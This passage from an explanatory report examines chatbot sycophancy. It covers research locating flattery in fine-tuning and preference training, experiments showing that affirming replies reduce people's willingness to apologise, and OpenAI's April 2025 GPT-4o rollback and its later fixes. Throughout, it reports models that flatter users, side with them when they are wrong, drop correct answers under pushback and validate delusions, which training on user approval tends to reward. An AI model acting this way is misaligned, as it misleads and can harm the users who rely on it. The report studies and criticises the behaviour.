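No one in these simulations earned anything from usage, so training on ratings alone can produce flattery and much worse behavior. But the researchers wrote the instructions that made some simulated users reward harm, and the experiments can't show how many real people rate replies that way. Money can also influence which feedback a company trains on. Williams and colleagues note that user ratings are free to the company, unlike paid annotation, and that training on user satisfaction can increase usage. Paid raters are also harder to exploit individually, since the model usually knows nothing about them. A company that switches to its customers' ratings to save money has made a commercial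 decision, even if it never intended the resulting flattery.

### Sycophancy that comes before the ratings

Most researchers have blamed human ratings for sycophancy, but few have checked whether it appears earlier in training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) did so in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, using three families of small models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. Two of the families, OLMo and Tülu, come from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit.

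The models were scored on three tests, each as a percentage where higher means more sycophantic. In the first, a user disputes a correct answer in mathematics or medicine with increasingly elaborate rebuttals, and the score is how often the model switches to a wrong answer. The second measures how often the model sides with the user's stated views on politics, philosophy or AI research, where 50% would be neutral. The third, ELEPHANT, scores whether replies to personal questions validate the user, avoid direct guidance or accept a doubtful premise.

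| Test | Model | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Shares the user's opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
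| Protects the user's self-image | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, and three of those four were in OLMo 3. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example replies, had already given the models at least 92% of the score they had after preference training. OLMo 3's largest later rise was 11.7 points on opinions, in a final stage that rewards answers a program can verify. That stage did not involve human approval, and the cause of the rise is unclear.

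Yang and colleagues then looked for the source in the training data. They located a pattern in each model's internal activity that corresponds to agreeing with the user, and measured how strongly each dataset triggered it. Fine-tuning examples triggered it about as strongly on average as preference examples, but the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples. In every model family, the four datasets that triggered the pattern most strongly were fine-tuning sets. These tended to contain subjective writing about named characters, with words such as "pleased" and "glad".

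This weakens the explanation that users' taste for praise made chatbots sycophantic. Developers chose the fine-tuning data, and Yang and colleagues point out that they also benefit from the engagement. But the same pattern appears in models from a non-profit, so the choice need not have been commercial.

However, commercial models that had themselves gone through preference training wrote a sizable part of the fine-tuning data, so the flattery could have come indirectly from human ratings. Yang and colleagues also found that, in all three families, the replies marked as better in the preference data were more sycophantic on average than the rejected ones. This is consistent with the 2023 findings on ratings, although the effect on these models was small.

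Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, think earlier studies disagreed partly because they measured two different behaviours. One is deferring to a claim that comes with the question, such as "I think the answer is B". The other is giving up an answer when the user objects. The researchers measured both in 13 versions of five families of small models, using multiple-choice questions.

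They also separated how far a suggestion moves a model from how sure the model was to begin with. The *gap* is the log of the probability the model gives its own answer minus the log of the probability it gives the suggested one. The *push* is how much the suggestion reduces the gap. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 80% and a wrong one 10%, so the gap is ln 8, or about 2.1. The user suggests the wrong answer, and the probabilities become 45% and 40%. The gap is now 0.1, so the push was 2.0, but the model's answer is the same. A less certain model that starts at 60% and 20% has a gap of only 1.1, so the same push would change its answer. A test that counts changed answers would rate the first model as more resistant, although the suggestion moved both equally.

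By this measure, every base model already deferred to claims in the question, and a professor's opinion influenced the models more than the opinion of a stranger who is usually wrong. Some of this deference is reasonable, since a professor's view is evidence. Later training made the models much more confident in their answers but did not greatly change which sources influenced them more.

In conversation, by contrast, base models mostly kept their answers when the user objected without offering a reason or an alternative. Versions with later training gave up correct answers more often at every level of certainty, and the released models gave up more than half of those they were unsure of. When the user named a wrong alternative, most of these models dropped even the answers they were surest of. One released model, Qwen2.5, gave way much less on answers it was sure of, so a developer can avoid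 the worst of this.

In the Tülu 3 family, Yao and colleagues found that models gave way most after supervised fine-tuning and less after preference training. Yang and colleagues found the same. The two papers disagree about base models, which dropped correct answers 59% to 78% of the time in Yang and colleagues' tests. Those tests used rebuttals with arguments and citations, and scored written replies, which base models often garble. Yao and colleagues read only the letter of the chosen option, which avoided garbled replies, but their results don't cover longer answers or models that reason before replying.

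The evidence therefore gives some support to Enrique Cortés-Rello's suggestion that chatbots learned to humour people from human writing, at least when they defer to a claim in the question. Backing down comes from later training, which the developer designs. Neither behaviour requires a company that profits from usage. The results don't show what the largest commercial models would do, since nearly all the models in both papers had 8 billion parameters or fewer.

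### How often chatbots side with the user

Myra Cheng and her colleagues published the broadest comparison between models and people, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, in *Science* in March 2026. They tested four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, from companies such as Meta and DeepSeek. The 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

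The researchers tested the models on three sets of messages. The first was 3,027 ordinary requests for advice. People endorsed the user's action in 39% of the replies that took a clear side, and the models' rate was 48% higher. The second was 2,000 Reddit posts in which the poster asked whether they were in the wrong and the community decided they were. The models sided with the poster in 51% of them. The third described harmful or dishonest acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto some work, and the models endorsed 47% of those.

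The results for the two sets without a Reddit verdict include only replies that clearly endorsed or rejected the action. Fewer than a third of a typical model's replies did so, though Cheng and colleagues got similar results when they included the rest. The human replies were top-voted Reddit comments and professional advice columns, which may be blunter than what a friend would say. The open-weight models also came from companies, so their flattery doesn't show what happens without a commercial motive. It does show that the behaviour isn't limited to companies that sell a popular chatbot subscription.

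*ELEPHANT* (2025), by Cheng's group, defines sycophancy more widely, using the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of *face*, the image of themselves that people want others to respect. A chatbot can protect a user's face by praising them when they are in the wrong, or by withholding guidance they need. Withholding guidance is harder to classify, since a counsellor who avoids telling clients what to do may be respecting their autonomy. The researchers ran the test on datasets that developers use for preference training and found that these rewarded sycophancy too.

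The final column of the table above gives more recent rates, published in November 2026. The released models protected the user's self-image in 74% to 87% of cases, sided with the user's opinions more than 90% of the time, and dropped correct answers in 43% to 68% of cases. These models have 3 to 8 billion parameters and are far smaller than the ones behind the main commercial chatbots. The commercial models in the *Science* paper date from 2025 or earlier, and its version of GPT‑4o was from November 2024, before the update that OpenAI withdrew. Neither set of figures covers the chatbots that most people were using at the end of 2026.

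### Why an operator might put up with it

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments, with 2,405 people in all, on how affirming replies affect the people who read them. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute in which Reddit had judged them to be wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with Reddit. Compared with the other group, those who read the affirming reply considered themselves 62% and 43% more in the right, respectively, and were 28% and 21% less willing to apologize or make amends. In the third, the live conversation about the participant's own conflict, the corresponding differences were 25% and 10%.

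The effect on people's judgement was the same whether the reply sounded warm or mechanical, and whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or a person. So a notice that the adviser is a machine would probably do little to protect them.

The 2025 preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* found that affirming replies improved measures an operator would care about. In both experiments, participants rated these replies 9% higher for quality, trusted the chatbot 6% to 9% more, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. Some called it "objective" or "fair". Participants mentioned objectivity about as often with the affirming chatbot as with the other one, so they seem not to have noticed the flattery and couldn't have lowered their ratings because of it.

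If an operator compared the two versions in an A/B test, the affirming one would do better on every measure the operator normally collects. The results would not include the apologies that users didn't make. The operator would therefore have a reason to release the affirming version whether it trusted the ratings or only wanted the return visits.

The live experiment probably overstates how much candour would put users off. The researchers asked for conflicts in which it was unclear who was at fault, but told the comparison chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". It must therefore have condemned some people who had done nothing wrong, and they had good reason to rate it lower. The imagined disputes were a fairer test, because the comparison reply agreed with what the community had decided, and the gaps in quality and intention to return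 were similar. But those participants were reading about somebody else's quarrel. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people liked an ordinary chatbot less when it was made more flattering. Neither team tested a chatbot that takes the user's side when the user is right and says so when the user is wrong.

All of these experiments also lasted a single session, so participants who decided not to apologize had not yet seen how that would affect the friendship. Participants rated their intention to return on a seven-point scale, so a 13% higher rating does not mean 13% more visits. People may tire of constant praise or come to rely on it, and only studies that follow them for weeks or months can show which.

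## How OpenAI came to release the April 2025 update

Two detailed accounts describe how OpenAI decided to release the update. The company gave its own in posts on 29 April and 2 May 2025. Hill and Valentino-DeVries gave the other in the New York Times that November, after interviewing more than 40 current and former employees. Some spoke with OpenAI's approval, and others anonymously because they feared losing their jobs. Neither account is neutral, because OpenAI had reason to present the release as an honest mistake, and employees who had lost an internal argument may have been the most eager to talk.

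### OpenAI's account

OpenAI updates ChatGPT's model by combining many small changes that its engineers first test separately. The changes proposed for April 2025 included better use of user feedback, better use of memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI thinks that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

For example, using invented figures, suppose training scores a frank reply 3 points above a flattering one. The feedback change moves the scores 1.5 points towards flattery, and the other two changes move them 1 point each. The frank reply stays ahead after any one or two of the changes, but all three together put the flattering reply ahead by half a point. Only a test of the combined model would catch this.

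OpenAI tested the combined model in four ways. It ran offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of questions and no live users, in areas such as mathematics, coding and personality. It ran safety evaluations, which could stop a launch but focused mostly on harm a malicious user might do with the model. Experienced staff talked to the model at length, in what the company calls "vibe checks". Finally, a small number of users tried it in an A/B test.

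None of these checks measured sycophancy directly. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance and on mirroring, in which a model copies its user's manner, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the people in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI, they were mainly concerned about the change in tone and style, and sycophancy was not an explicit item in the hands-on testing.

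The company therefore had to weigh good numbers against a few people's impressions. It launched the update because of the "positive signals from the users who tried out the model", and admitted a week later that this had been the wrong call.

### What employees told the New York Times

Hill and Valentino-DeVries start earlier, with Nick Turley, who joined OpenAI in 2022 to help develop products that make money and was head of ChatGPT by 2025. In early 2023 the company hired an audience-measurement firm to track how many people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Turley said this was controversial because until then researchers had cared whether a demonstration impressed people, not whether they kept using it.

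In March 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders received a run of puzzling emails. The senders said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked some of his deputies to look into it. The emails came before the April update, so whatever was wrong had already started by then.

For the April update, engineers made many versions of GPT‑4o and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. They A/B tested these, and a version that staff came to call HH stood out. Four employees said that users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back daily.

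HH then went to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, for a "vibe check." A member of the team told the reporters that HH felt off because it was too eager to prolong the conversation and to validate the user with extravagant language. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI released HH despite the team's concerns.

### From rollout to rollback

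- **Thursday 24 April:** OpenAI begins the rollout.
- **Friday 25 April:** It completes the rollout, and Altman announces a model with improved "intelligence and personality". The release note, which the technology site BGR quotes, promises a "more proactive" GPT‑4o that is better at guiding conversations.
- **Saturday 26 April:** Altman has already conceded that the model "glazes too much" (slang for laying on praise), according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).
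- **Sunday 27 April:** He admits that more than one recent update has made the model "too sycophant-y and annoying", as Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* reports. Late that night OpenAI changes the system prompt.
- **Monday 28 April:** Teams meet in an improvised war room at the company's San Francisco headquarters, and the rollback begins.
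- **Tuesday 29 April:** Altman says that free users are back on the older version and that paying users should follow later that day, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025).

Sunday's change was a patch to the model's standing instructions, which a company can edit in minutes without retraining the model. Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI described it as an antidote to a system message that had unintended effects. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) sets leaked copies of the two versions side by side. The launch version instructed the model to adapt to the user over the course of the conversation, which makes the similar wording quoted by a Reddit user more credible.

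So part of the flattery may have come from an instruction OpenAI wrote rather than from training. The instruction can't have been the whole cause, or OpenAI could have kept the new model and rewritten the prompt. OpenAI said its patch to the prompt mitigated "much of the negative impact", but it still fully rolled back the update.

### The version OpenAI went back to

OpenAI restored a version from late March that staff called GG. In both of its posts, OpenAI described GG as more balanced than the model it had withdrawn, which may well be true, but it did not mention that GG was one of the updates Altman had called too sycophantic two days before the first post. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG had improved the model's performance in mathematics, science and coding, and OpenAI would have lost those gains by restoring an earlier version.

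We can learn more about OpenAI's priorities from its choice of GG than from its withdrawal of HH, because far fewer people were complaining about GG. When OpenAI made GG the default again for hundreds of millions of people, its chief executive had already said publicly that the model flattered people too much.

This still doesn't prove that OpenAI put usage first. Users also benefit from a model that is better at mathematics and coding, and a company that cared only about its users might have accepted some flattery in exchange while it worked on a fix. Altman promised further fixes to the personality that same week. Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not report that anyone defended GG because people returned to it more often.

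### Where the accounts disagree

Both accounts trace the problem to the same step in training. OpenAI wrote that the new thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal had helped weaken the main reward signal. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams who examined HH found that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. But OpenAI's post probably drew on the same inquiry, so the two accounts don't independently confirm each other.

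OpenAI describes the warnings as testers' vague feeling about tone, while the employees say the responsible team had identified the fault and was discussing it by name. Both accounts could be literally true if the Slack channel didn't count as part of the formal hands-on testing, and OpenAI did say that staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT‑4o "for a while". But the difference affects how much blame the company deserves, because managers who overruled a vague feeling are easier to excuse than managers who overruled a correct diagnosis.

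The accounts also differ on which numbers favoured the launch. OpenAI gave no results for usage and said only that users had liked the model. The employees said that HH also won on daily returns. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, published in August 2025, openly says that the company tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly and cares less about time spent or clicks.

Some later summaries go beyond the evidence. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* calls return rates the "decisive" measure of success and reads the Times report as suggesting that OpenAI systematically maximized retention. In the Times, Hill and Valentino-DeVries wrote only that the return rate had become "an important measuring stick" by April 2025.

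### Approval was already in the training

OpenAI's two posts are not quite consistent about users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. On 29 April, OpenAI wrote as if it routinely trained its models on them, but three days later it described them as an additional signal introduced with the update. The programmer Simon Willison was surprised that this signal seemed to be new, since OpenAI had been collecting the ratings for a couple of years.

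*As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025), a repost of a December 2025 Wall Street Journal report, suggests that OpenAI added the thumbs ratings late to a method it already relied on. ChatGPT was showing users pairs of replies millions of times a day and recording which one they preferred. OpenAI trained GPT‑4o on those choices, and staff called the method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization".

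According to people who worked on the model, early versions that had a lot of this training barely improved on internal tests of science and reasoning but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where people compare replies from two models and pick one. Users may have been rewarding flattery, or the replies may have become clearer or friendlier in ways that a science test doesn't measure.

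The same people said that engineers kept relying on these signals in later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe. The signals had also raised the number of daily active users. One person who worked on the model called the increase "a 'wow' bump", and managers praised GPT‑4o's contribution to the daily user count at company meetings. If these accounts are right, OpenAI's explanation for April covers only the last step of a longer process, in which the company had become used to treating users' choices as the measure of a good model.

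### How the three views fare

Most of this fits a single-principal failure. OpenAI trained on momentary approval, got a model that pursued it, and then judged the model with an A/B test that measured the same thing, so the test wasn't an independent check. Return rates would have added little, since flattery can raise those too. The vibe check was the only test that didn't tend to favor flattery.

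According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Anthropic had built an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022, and OpenAI was working on its own in April 2025 but had not finished it. OpenAI could have caught HH's sycophancy by delaying the launch until that test was ready, which weakens ignorance as a defence.

On the operator–user view, nobody did that because a team that doubted HH had to persuade managers to give up a version that was winning on the company's own measures, while those who wanted to launch only had to cite the results. OpenAI said that before April it reviewed behaviour issues less formally than the safety risks that could block a release. If the return rate influenced the launch, Lange would count that as a conflict of interest. But if users also preferred HH by a wide margin, OpenAI would have launched it without looking at return rates, so its interest in usage would not have changed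 the outcome.

In an August 2025 post, OpenAI told users "Our goals are aligned with yours", arguing that people who get real help will keep subscribing. The April update is evidence against this argument, because for a few days the measure that was supposed to show the alignment favoured a version that OpenAI then withdrew as harmful.

The people who liked HH in the A/B test and the members of the public who hated it were mostly different people, so the inner-conflict view doesn't explain why their reactions differed. Many of the critics were also deliberately testing the model, and had no inner conflict about wanting praise. One asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the model said it had potential.

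They also knew something that the people in the A/B test didn't. Someone told that his idea is brilliant may believe it until he sees hundreds of strangers post screenshots of the same praise. He then knows the praise is worthless, but what he wants hasn't changed. OpenAI's first explanation, that it had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time, leaves more room for inner conflict, since a person may enjoy the first compliment and resent the twentieth. Neither account includes data on the same users over a long enough period to show whether they were in conflict or just better informed.

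### What internal documents would show

Company records could decide several of these points:

| Record | Would support bad measurement | Would support the operator's interest |
|---|---|---|
| Results for HH and the other finalists | HH led clearly on users' preferences | HH beat a less flattering version only on daily returns |
| Model Behavior's Slack channel | Messages are vague, or never reached the people who decided | Messages name the flattery before 24 April, and the people who decided had read them |
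| Training experiments with user signals | Nobody had compared different weights | Staff found that a lower weight reduced both flattery and usage, and the company kept the higher one |
| The choice of GG | Older versions were much worse at tasks users needed | Staff rejected a less flattering version because they expected usage to fall |

The A/B logs could also provide evidence about inner conflict. If the same people rated HH highly on the first day and lower each day after, they were tiring of it, and a longer test would have caught the problem. If their ratings stayed high to the end, OpenAI would have needed other evidence, such as asking those people later about the advice they had taken.

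Outsiders may eventually see some of these records. On 12 June 2026, a coalition of 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI for records on subjects including model sycophancy and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). The families and states suing the company can also request the records.

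## What OpenAI changed after the rollback

After OpenAI withdrew the April 2025 update, it knew that following users' approval could produce a harmful model. Its response is a test of its motives, because some of the fixes risked making ChatGPT less popular. Over the next eighteen months, the company made the chatbot less flattering and more careful with people in distress. It also tried to win back users who found the safer version cold.

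### GPT‑5's change in tone

In its post of 4 August 2025, OpenAI said it had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness, though it gave no details. It admitted that GPT‑4o had sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency. It also began interrupting long sessions to ask whether it was a good time for a break. By Kleinberg and colleagues' reasoning, the number of people who stop at such a prompt is a clue to how many were staying out of impulse. OpenAI could use that number to place the reminders where they help users most, or where they end the fewest conversations.

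GPT‑5 became the default the same month. OpenAI measured it as more than two-thirds less sycophantic than its predecessor, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. OpenAI also said the model gave poor replies in mental-health emergencies at least 25% less often than GPT‑4o.

Outside testers broadly agreed that GPT‑5 was safer. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews technology for families, worked with Stanford psychiatrists to compare the two models. GPT‑5 was better at detecting mental-health problems but missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. An MIT lab found that it responded much better in simulated crises but was still weak when users said they felt addicted to chatbots. Addiction is the problem where good advice most clearly means using chatbots less, but this weakness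 alone doesn't show that OpenAI neglected it for that reason.

The launch of GPT‑5 is a poor test of whether OpenAI would accept lower usage. Companies release new models expecting people to like them, so OpenAI may not have foreseen a drop. When users protested, it restored GPT‑4o for paying subscribers within days.

### The October update and the distress estimates

On 3 October 2025 OpenAI updated GPT‑5 again, with help from more than 170 clinicians who wrote ideal replies and rated the model's own. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives results for three kinds of concern:

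| Concern | Weekly users showing signs | Earlier GPT‑5 on hard test | Updated GPT‑5 on same test | Drop in undesired replies compared with GPT‑4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 0.07% | 27% | 92% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 77% | 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 50% | 97% | 42% |

The two hard-test columns show how often an automated grader found the replies acceptable. The last column is based on clinicians' judgments of replies. The suicide estimate covers only users whose conversations contained explicit signs of planning or intent.

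The rise from 27% to 92% probably overstates the improvement. In an addendum to GPT‑5's system card (the safety report that accompanies a model), OpenAI said it had built the new tests around cases its existing models handled badly. Suppose two equally good models each fail one conversation in ten at random. On a test made up of the first model's failures, the first model would score 0% and the second about 90%.

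OpenAI also estimated that undesired replies in real conversations had fallen by 65% for the first two concerns and by about 80% for emotional reliance. Those figures avoid the selection problem but depend on the company's own definitions of a good reply. Clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

OpenAI's estimates of how many users are in distress are less certain still. A team analysed a sample of conversations using written guides to the signs of each problem. Because these problems are so rare, a small change in method makes a large difference to the estimate. Suppose that 7 users in 10,000 show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that finds 6 of them and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the other users will flag about 16 in total, giving an estimate of 0.16%. A stricter detector that finds 3 and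 wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 will flag about 4, giving an estimate of 0.04%. OpenAI acknowledged that its figures included some false positives and could change materially.

Mental-health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI might be understating the risk, since studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking. Both figures could be right, because OpenAI counted people who already showed signs in a given week, while the professionals were worried about everyone whom constant validation might push toward delusion. OpenAI's estimate doesn't show that ChatGPT caused the signs, and many of the people it counted would have been unwell without it.

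Some reports made the total look more exact than it was. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* puts it at about three million people a week, roughly the result of adding the three percentages and applying the sum to 800 million users. But OpenAI warned that some users fall into more than one group, so the sum counts some people more than once.

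The timing of the estimates matters more for judging OpenAI, because the team took its sample after GPT‑5 had replaced GPT‑4o as the default. The results therefore can't show how many people were in difficulty that spring, when the flattery was at its worst. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company wasn't yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress then.

The October update does count in OpenAI's favour, because the company trained the model to steer attached users towards other people. In its published example, a user says that they like talking to AI more than to real people, and the model answers that it is there to add to what people give them, not replace it. The reply ends by asking what makes these conversations feel easier. A good counsellor might ask the same question, but it also gives the user a reason to keep typing. Still, OpenAI probably gave up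 little, since it would have lost only about one weekly user in 670 even if everyone with signs of heightened attachment had left.

### Code Orange

That same October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that he described "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and said the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

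This is a better test than the launch of GPT‑5, because by then OpenAI believed that the safer model had hurt the company. It kept the safety training and let users choose warmer personalities, such as "friendly", instead of accepting the damage or making a more validating model the default again. Altman had explained in mid-October that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues".

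Letting users choose a personality is a reasonable response to people who had complained of losing a friend. But OpenAI also had evidence linking heavy use to poor wellbeing. In late 2024, its researchers and a team at MIT surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. Those who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely people may use it more, so the study doesn't prove that the chatbot harmed them, but it gave OpenAI a reason to check how its additional daily users were faring.

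A 5% goal for daily users doesn't require anyone to spend longer with the chatbot, since a person who asks one question a day counts as much as one who talks for hours. But it does give OpenAI a reason to favor whichever personality people return to, whether or not it flatters them.

In December, alarmed partly by Google's progress, Altman sent staff a "code red" memo ordering them to put ChatGPT's personalization, speed and reliability ahead of other projects. According to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a 'code red'*, Turley said the team wanted the chatbot to feel "more intuitive and personal". Personalization can help people, but it needs scrutiny here because OpenAI had already found that memory makes sycophancy worse in some cases.

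### The adult mode that never arrived

In 2021, after its staff argued over the companion app Replika, OpenAI barred outside developers from using its models for adult content. In October 2025 Altman announced that verified adults would be able to have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. He defended the plan by saying that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*).

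OpenAI delayed ChatGPT's adult mode twice and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Thurrott's *OpenAI is No Longer Working on 'Adult Mode' for ChatGPT* quotes the *Financial Times* on objections that the feature could encourage unhealthy attachment and expose minors to sexual content. OpenAI said it wanted to study the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026).

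Here OpenAI gave up a feature that would probably have raised usage, partly because of concerns about attachment. But a feature is easier to give up before anyone has used it. Investors objected as well as staff and advisers, so the company may have been protecting its reputation. It was also cutting back more generally, and shut down its video app, Sora, the same week.

### Why OpenAI retired GPT‑4o

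OpenAI gave different reasons for retiring GPT‑4o in public and in private. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that almost all usage had moved to GPT‑5.2, and that it had improved the newer models' personality and now offered controls for warmth and enthusiasm. It did not mention harm. In internal meetings, officials said the company found GPT‑4o's potential for harmful outcomes difficult to contain and preferred to move users to safer models, according to people briefed on the decision who spoke to the *Wall Street Journal* (reprinted in To Vima).

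The private reason is the better one for users, but it raises the question of why OpenAI waited. In a public question session in late October 2025, Altman said that GPT‑4o "was causing some users harm that they really didn't want", but he also promised that paying adults could keep it, at least for the time being. They kept it for about three and a half more months. Jay Edelson, a lawyer for some of the families suing OpenAI, argues that the company should have acted sooner.

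OpenAI could reply that the adults who kept GPT‑4o chose it knowingly, since they had to pay at least $20 a month and select it from a menu for every new chat. That is a stronger sign of considered preference than a thumbs-up, and the #Keep4o users complained that OpenAI was overriding it. Even so, the retirement is weak evidence that OpenAI put safety before usage. The company had given way to protest in August 2025, and by the time it refused to do so again, only 0.1% of users were choosing the model each day. Most of them could move to another OpenAI model.

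### Advertising and the promise about time

*Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), published in January, set out OpenAI's rules for advertisements before any had run. Advertisements would not influence answers and would appear below them, separate and labeled. OpenAI would not show them to users it believed to be under 18 or place them near topics such as mental health. The company also said, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT."

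A column in Advisor Perspectives (2026) called this the promise that OpenAI would find hardest to keep. The promise is also narrower than it sounds, because OpenAI still tracks whether people return. Suppose someone who used to talk to ChatGPT for an hour every Sunday now visits for five minutes every day. Her time falls from 60 minutes a week to 35, while her active days rise from one to seven. OpenAI could aim for that change, count it as growth and still keep its promise. The change might be good for her, if the Sunday hour was the unhealthy habit.

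Excluding mental-health topics from advertising removes the most obvious temptation, since OpenAI earns nothing directly from ads in those conversations. But the exclusion may not cover a nightly chat about a quarrel with a sister.

Whether OpenAI profits from longer conversations depends on ad prices. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's ChatGPT ads just went cost-per-click*, a leaked presentation from March 2026 listed prices as low as $15 per thousand ad views, a quarter of the launch price. Suppose, as before, that flattery leads someone to send 100 more messages a month, at a cost of two cents each. With an ad under every reply, those messages would bring in $6 at the launch price but only $1.50 at the lower price, against a cost of $2. If only one reply in four carried an ad, OpenAI would lose money on them at either price. So advertising gives OpenAI less reason to prolong conversations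 than critics often assume, though each return visit is another chance to show an ad.

OpenAI tells advertisers on its help page that they can also pay by the click. The system chooses ads partly from the "context and intent" of the conversation. A company paid by the click gains most from knowing what a user is ready to buy, and people tell a flattering confidant a lot about themselves. OpenAI says free users can avoid ads by accepting fewer free messages each day or moving to a higher plan.

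### What the newer models show

By 2026 OpenAI was testing for harms that its launch tests had not covered in April 2025. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a system card published in October, covers a mental-health benchmark and simulated conversations in which a difficult user pressures the model. OpenAI says that its newer models followed its policies in about 99% of replies in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. In two outside studies also cited by Digital Trends, researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London found GPT‑5.2 substantially safer than GPT‑4o, and Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, found that GPT‑5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence.

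Some of these improvements did not lower user approval. In 2026 OpenAI gave ChatGPT "safety summaries", which help it recognize danger that becomes clear only over time. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without them, so any company would make a change like that.

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI updated GPT‑6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT and the cheap Go plan, to make its replies shorter and less flattering. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that the new version made more factual errors than the old one on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the August model. Its replies to health questions were about 12% shorter in tests, and its score on the mental-health benchmark fell from 51.73 to 48.68.

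That fall is probably not just chance. The new score has a standard error of about 0.97, and if the old score was equally uncertain and the two are independent, the difference of 3.05 is about 2.2 times its own standard error. An update can therefore make a chatbot less flattering but slightly worse for someone in distress, perhaps because a shorter reply leaves out questions or advice the person needed. OpenAI did not publish a comparison showing how much the flattery had fallen.

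The update doesn't reveal much about motives either. Shorter replies normally cost less to produce, so a company has its own reason to want them from a model it offers for free. The main model for Plus and Pro subscribers did not change, and Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?* describes it as the more talkative one. Subscribers may like it that way, but their cancellations also cost OpenAI the most.

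### A company that values both

OpenAI's conduct fits an operator that gives usage some weight but not unlimited weight. It worked hardest on the rare conversations that could end in death or psychosis, and it brought back the warmth that many people enjoyed, though that warmth might do each of them a little harm. The earlier calculation of an operator's threshold predicts this pattern.

An operator that cared only about users might have acted similarly. It too would have started with the worst cases, and might have restored a friendlier tone because adults asked for one. Growth doesn't settle the question either. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT more often over time, and by October it had more than 900 million weekly users. Without the safety work, it might have grown faster, or more slowly if people had stopped trusting it.

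Anthropic's record has the same gap. It tested for sycophancy early and published a study of conversations with Claude. Both are good measurement work, but neither shows whether the company has ever released a model it expected people to use less.

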